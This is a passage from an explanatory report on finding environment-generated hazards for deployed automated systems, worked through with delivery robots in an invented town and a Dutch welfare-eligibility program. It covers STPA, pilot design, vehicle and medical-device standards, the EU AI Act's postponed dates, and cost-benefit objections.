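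Complaints are a weaker signal. Coco runs 50 to 100 delivery robots in Santa Monica, and the city receives few complaints about them, according to the official who manages its programme, quoted in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). That may mean the robots cause little trouble, or that people who have to squeeze past one don't know whom to call.

### How STPA finds failures without broken parts

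System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis by the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. Older methods usually trace an accident back to a part that broke or a person who made a mistake. STPA looks for inadequate control, which includes unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed. For the delivery robots, its four steps could go like this:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be an injury to a wheelchair user, and the hazard a robot standing still on the only kerb ramp.
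2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Dispatch software gives the robots routes, the robots report their positions, and remote workers can take over.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each instruction, the analysts ask what would happen if somebody gave it, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or kept it in force for too long or too short a time. An instruction to stop whenever the connection fails is sensible on a wide pavement and unsafe on a ramp.
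4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The dispatch software might send a robot down a narrow street on collection day because nobody has given it the council's calendar.

A search for broken parts would find none in the last scenario, because the residents put their bins out on the right day, the software chose the shortest route, and the robot correctly stopped at an obstacle.

*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to software that learns by trial and error, points out that STPA analyses the worst case. An analyst therefore cannot drop a hazard just because the situation behind it is rated as rare. But STPA doesn't predict how often a situation will occur, so a company still needs exposure estimates to decide what to fix first.

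In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, and software that makes images for film storyboards. They found that STPA's four steps worked for all three but needed some adaptation.

One difficulty was deciding what controls what. Officially, the sepsis model only advises and the doctor decides. But if a hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the model in effect controls the doctor, and a false alarm becomes more dangerous even though the software hasn't changed. The researchers also found missing feedback between teams. For example, some developers used data collected earlier by other people and had no way to tell those people about problems. The researchers added a type of scenario for AI systems whose abilities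 change faster than their safeguards, through retraining, updates or wider use.

This is good evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods, because Rismani and colleagues didn't compare it with another method or check which scenarios later happened. One researcher did all three analyses, using information that ranged from a single meeting and a published paper to eight months of regular meetings.

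### What people in the setting can add

The diagram in the second step depends on what the people drawing it know. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked people outside the development team to help draw one for Avola, a system that Dutch city caseworkers use to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that experts have translated from the law and does not use machine learning. The researchers drew a first diagram from the city's public register of algorithms, and six people then corrected it in two three-hour workshops.

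Each group added different things. City staff filled in which politicians approve the system and receive its risk assessments. Staff of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, suggested that a check could fail because a resident's official records were out of date. People from civil society organisations asked about caseworkers' working conditions. The register stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision, but a caseworker who is short of time and has to justify any disagreement in writing may accept the program's recommendation.

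The researchers combined these points into a scenario in which an old record leads to a wrong recommendation, the caseworker accepts it and an eligible person gets nothing. Nobody showed that this had happened, but the city had no basis for calling the scenario rare, because its own impact assessment gave no error rate for Avola and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

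The study included neither benefit claimants nor Avola's developers. The ombudsman's staff also doubted that a diagram suited them, because their work starts from what happens to a person. A developer might learn more by asking them about recent cases.

For the robots, the company could ask people such as refuse collectors, school crossing wardens, and residents who use wheelchairs or scooters. A refuse collector may know that crews leave empty bins in the middle of the pavement when they are behind schedule, which no calendar would show. These people are better at identifying situations than at estimating how often they occur, because everyone remembers striking events more easily than ordinary ones. Once they have identified a situation, the company should count how often it happens.

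### What a pilot must keep unchanged

A pilot is evidence about the later service only if the two are alike in the ways that affect exposure and failure. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety specialists discussed a practice they had seen in industry. A company drives a car a certain distance without a crash while a safety driver is on board, then uses that record to predict how the car will perform without a safety driver.

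The specialists saw several problems. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, which it may not. Drives in different weather and traffic are hard to combine into one figure. The company may argue that a crash doesn't count because it was extremely rare or because the next version fixes the fault. If the company excludes crashes for being rare, its record will seem to confirm that they are rare.

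A company should therefore keep these things the same between the pilot and the launch, or repeat the part of the pilot that a change affects:

- the software version and its settings
- the order of any checks, and who carries them out
- the data that the system uses, including how far back they go
- the number of machines or cases for each member of staff
- the mix of places, hours and seasons
- the definition of a failure, which the company should write down before the pilot starts

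HMRC's child benefit scheme changed several of these after its pilot, which made the pilot's error rate a poor forecast.

A pilot of ten robots cannot reproduce every condition of the full deployment. If the five remote workers are already on duty, each looks after two robots, compared with 20 after launch. The company can compensate by sending the workers 40 simulated requests at once.

The company can also choose where the pilot robots go. By the 3/n rule, it needs 300 encounters with school crowds and no blockages to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Ten robots on ordinary deliveries would meet ten such crowds a week, so this would take 30 weeks of term. If all ten passed a school after closing each day, it would take six weeks. The company can estimate the failure rate from these results, but it has to use information from the schools and its own delivery routes to estimate how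 often robots will meet these crowds.

### What the vehicle standards expect

Under ISO 21448, vehicle developers search for hazardous scenarios they do not yet know about. They test, add what they find to the specification, and repeat until the remaining risk is reasonable. This process allows for gaps in the first specification, but Koopman and Widen object that it still relies on developers finding enough of the scenarios before release, which may be impossible if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail.

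UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, puts more weight on what happens after release. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard includes long lists of things to consider so that developers are less likely to overlook an unusual part of the environment. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true.

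One claim in the robots' safety case might be that they meet bins on no more than 0.2% of trips. If the company measured 2%, it would have to revise the safety case even if nobody had been hurt. This check works only for claims somebody has written down, so if the company never thought of bins, it has no indicator for them.

Neither standard is compulsory in the United States, so a developer there can decide how closely to follow them.

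### Medical devices in the United States

US rules for medical devices, including those that use AI, rely heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer generally must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The FDA can also order manufacturers to study certain higher-risk devices after they go on sale.

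These rules can miss situations that the deployment environment generates. If an eye-screening system rejects two in five photographs because a clinic's room is too bright, it is working as designed, and a patient who never reaches the hospital may not appear in any report. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance in use.

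### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more direct about what a developer must foresee. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider of a high-risk AI system must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using it as intended. The provider must also estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, evaluate further risks that appear in monitoring data, and adopt measures against the identified risks. Foreseeable misuse includes misuse that may result from "interaction with other systems", according to Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*.

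The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. The robot company cannot build a kerb ramp, but it can design routes that avoid corners without one. The council's ownership of the kerb alone would therefore not put the risk from a missing ramp outside the duty.

After release, providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents. Springlex lists these as death or serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Forcing a scooter user into the road for a minute would probably not count unless somebody was hurt, so the company would have to find such cases through its own monitoring.

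Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, and the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October, gives the current dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

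The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. Until the others appear, providers have little official detail on how hard they must look for a foreseeable risk.

The amendment will also stop most of the Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machines, which probably include delivery robots. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements, including those on risk management, monitoring and incident reports, into the EU's machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

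The amendment's narrower definition of "safety component" could matter more for environment-generated situations. AI in a product is high-risk mainly when it is a safety component, and the amendment excludes software that the provider intends solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience. The robot's pedestrian detector should count because it exists to prevent injuries. The dispatch software might not, since its purpose is to deliver food quickly, even though it sends robots past schools at closing time.

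Many welfare systems would also be exempt because the Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, as Universal Credit's program does.

### Safety without a complete description

These laws and standards mostly require a developer to describe the environment and show that the system is safe in it. Koopman and Widen propose requiring acceptable safety in any environment the system encounters, not only the one described, because nobody can assume that the description is complete or that the environment will stay the same. They would require a system to detect when it has left the conditions it was built for and respond in a way that keeps the risk acceptable.

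They therefore remove the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. They also widen the definition of risk from single losses to patterns of losses, such as many failures at once or repeated harm to the same group. Under this definition, 40 robots stopping together would itself be a risk, as would a concentration of blockages in the old quarter.

Koopman and Widen don't expect designers to predict every such pattern. They suggest rules that limit behaviour whatever the cause, such as a robotaxi avoiding a road where another is already stuck. A similar rule for the delivery robots would be never to stop on a kerb ramp. It would help in a power cut, a software fault or a situation nobody had thought of, and engineers wouldn't need to know how often any of them occurs.

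The proposal is hard to carry out because a system has to recognise that it is outside its limits. Koopman and Widen explain why this is difficult for machine learning. If the training data include too few people in yellow clothes, the software may not identify a construction worker in yellow as a person, and nothing will trigger more caution. There may also be no safe response. A robot that cannot move because its motor has failed on a ramp will break the rule no matter how well it has learned the rule.

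So exposure estimates are still necessary under the proposal. A rule against stopping on ramps reduces the harm from surprises, but the company still needs to know that 560 trips a week will involve a missing ramp to decide whether to serve the old quarter.

### Is the list endless?

A developer could object that the search would never end, because a town contains an unlimited number of possible situations. The specialists in the paper by Troubitsyna and colleagues agreed that some unknowns will always remain for systems in the real world.

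The procedure lists the organizations that produce situations, which are far fewer than the situations themselves. One call to a school can reveal closing times, sports days and the week when builders will close the main gate. A company can reasonably stop when further interviews keep turning up situations it has already recorded or ones too rare to change the design.

This defence covers only situations produced by a mechanism the company can identify. For others, such as a pattern of shadows that the robot mistakes for a step, the company still needs to test broadly and limit the robot's behaviour.

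### Is it too expensive?

Deciding whether a safety measure is worthwhile requires an estimate of exposure. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes the usual method of comparing the expected harm with the cost of preventing it.

Suppose better software would halve the blockages at missing ramps and cost £100,000 a year. It would prevent 182 blockages a year on the pilot's figures, at £549 each, but 728 on the revised figures, at £137 each. If the company is willing to pay up to £300 to prevent a blockage, it would reject the software on the pilot's figures and buy it on the revised ones. A company that skips estimating exposure to save money may therefore make the wrong choice about much larger sums.

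Searching for these situations can take little time or money. The two workshops on Avola took 18 hours of the participants' time, although the researchers spent more time on preparation and analysis. For the robots, collection calendars and term dates are free.

Some remedies also require only small changes. If the company used bicycle couriers for the 960 weekly trips with narrow streets with bins, missing ramps or school crowds, it would give up 7% of its robot trips and avoid 53 of the 55 expected blockages. Such a change is easier to make before launch, and the *Johnson* ruling suggests that judges may expect an exception when it leaves the basic design intact.

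The objection is stronger for a small company that wants to operate in 50 towns, each with its own calendar and old quarter. It could start with the towns where it expects the most trips, but people in the others would then bear more risk. Goodall points out that weighing costs against total harm can be unfair when the people at risk are not those who benefit. That applies here because most of the people the robots block will not have ordered food.

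### Should the town fix the pavement instead?

Some problems are better fixed in the environment than in the AI system. Camron Bridgford, a consultant on a four-city trial of delivery robots that began in 2021, told Next City that the biggest barriers were missing pavements, poor kerb ramps and neglected maintenance. Residents at public meetings asked why the city was worrying about robots when their children could not walk safely to school. A new ramp helps wheelchair users and parents with prams as well as robots, whereas better robot software helps people only when they are near a robot. Likewise, correcting an out-of-date population register would help everyone whose benefits depend on it, including people whose cases never go through Avola.

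Robot companies can help with such repairs. Washington, D.C. and West Hollywood are working with them to track pavement problems. Coco also reports the obstacles its robots encounter to a navigation app for blind people.

In the invented town, building every missing ramp would prevent 28 of the 55 weekly blockages. Most of the other 27 come from bins and school crowds, which are not faults the council could repair, because the town needs its rubbish collected and its children have to go home.

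The ramps would also take time. If the council needs five years to build them and the robots arrive next spring, the robots would cause about 7,000 blockages in the old quarter before the ramps are finished. The company could instead use couriers there at first and bring in the robots street by street as the council finishes the ramps.
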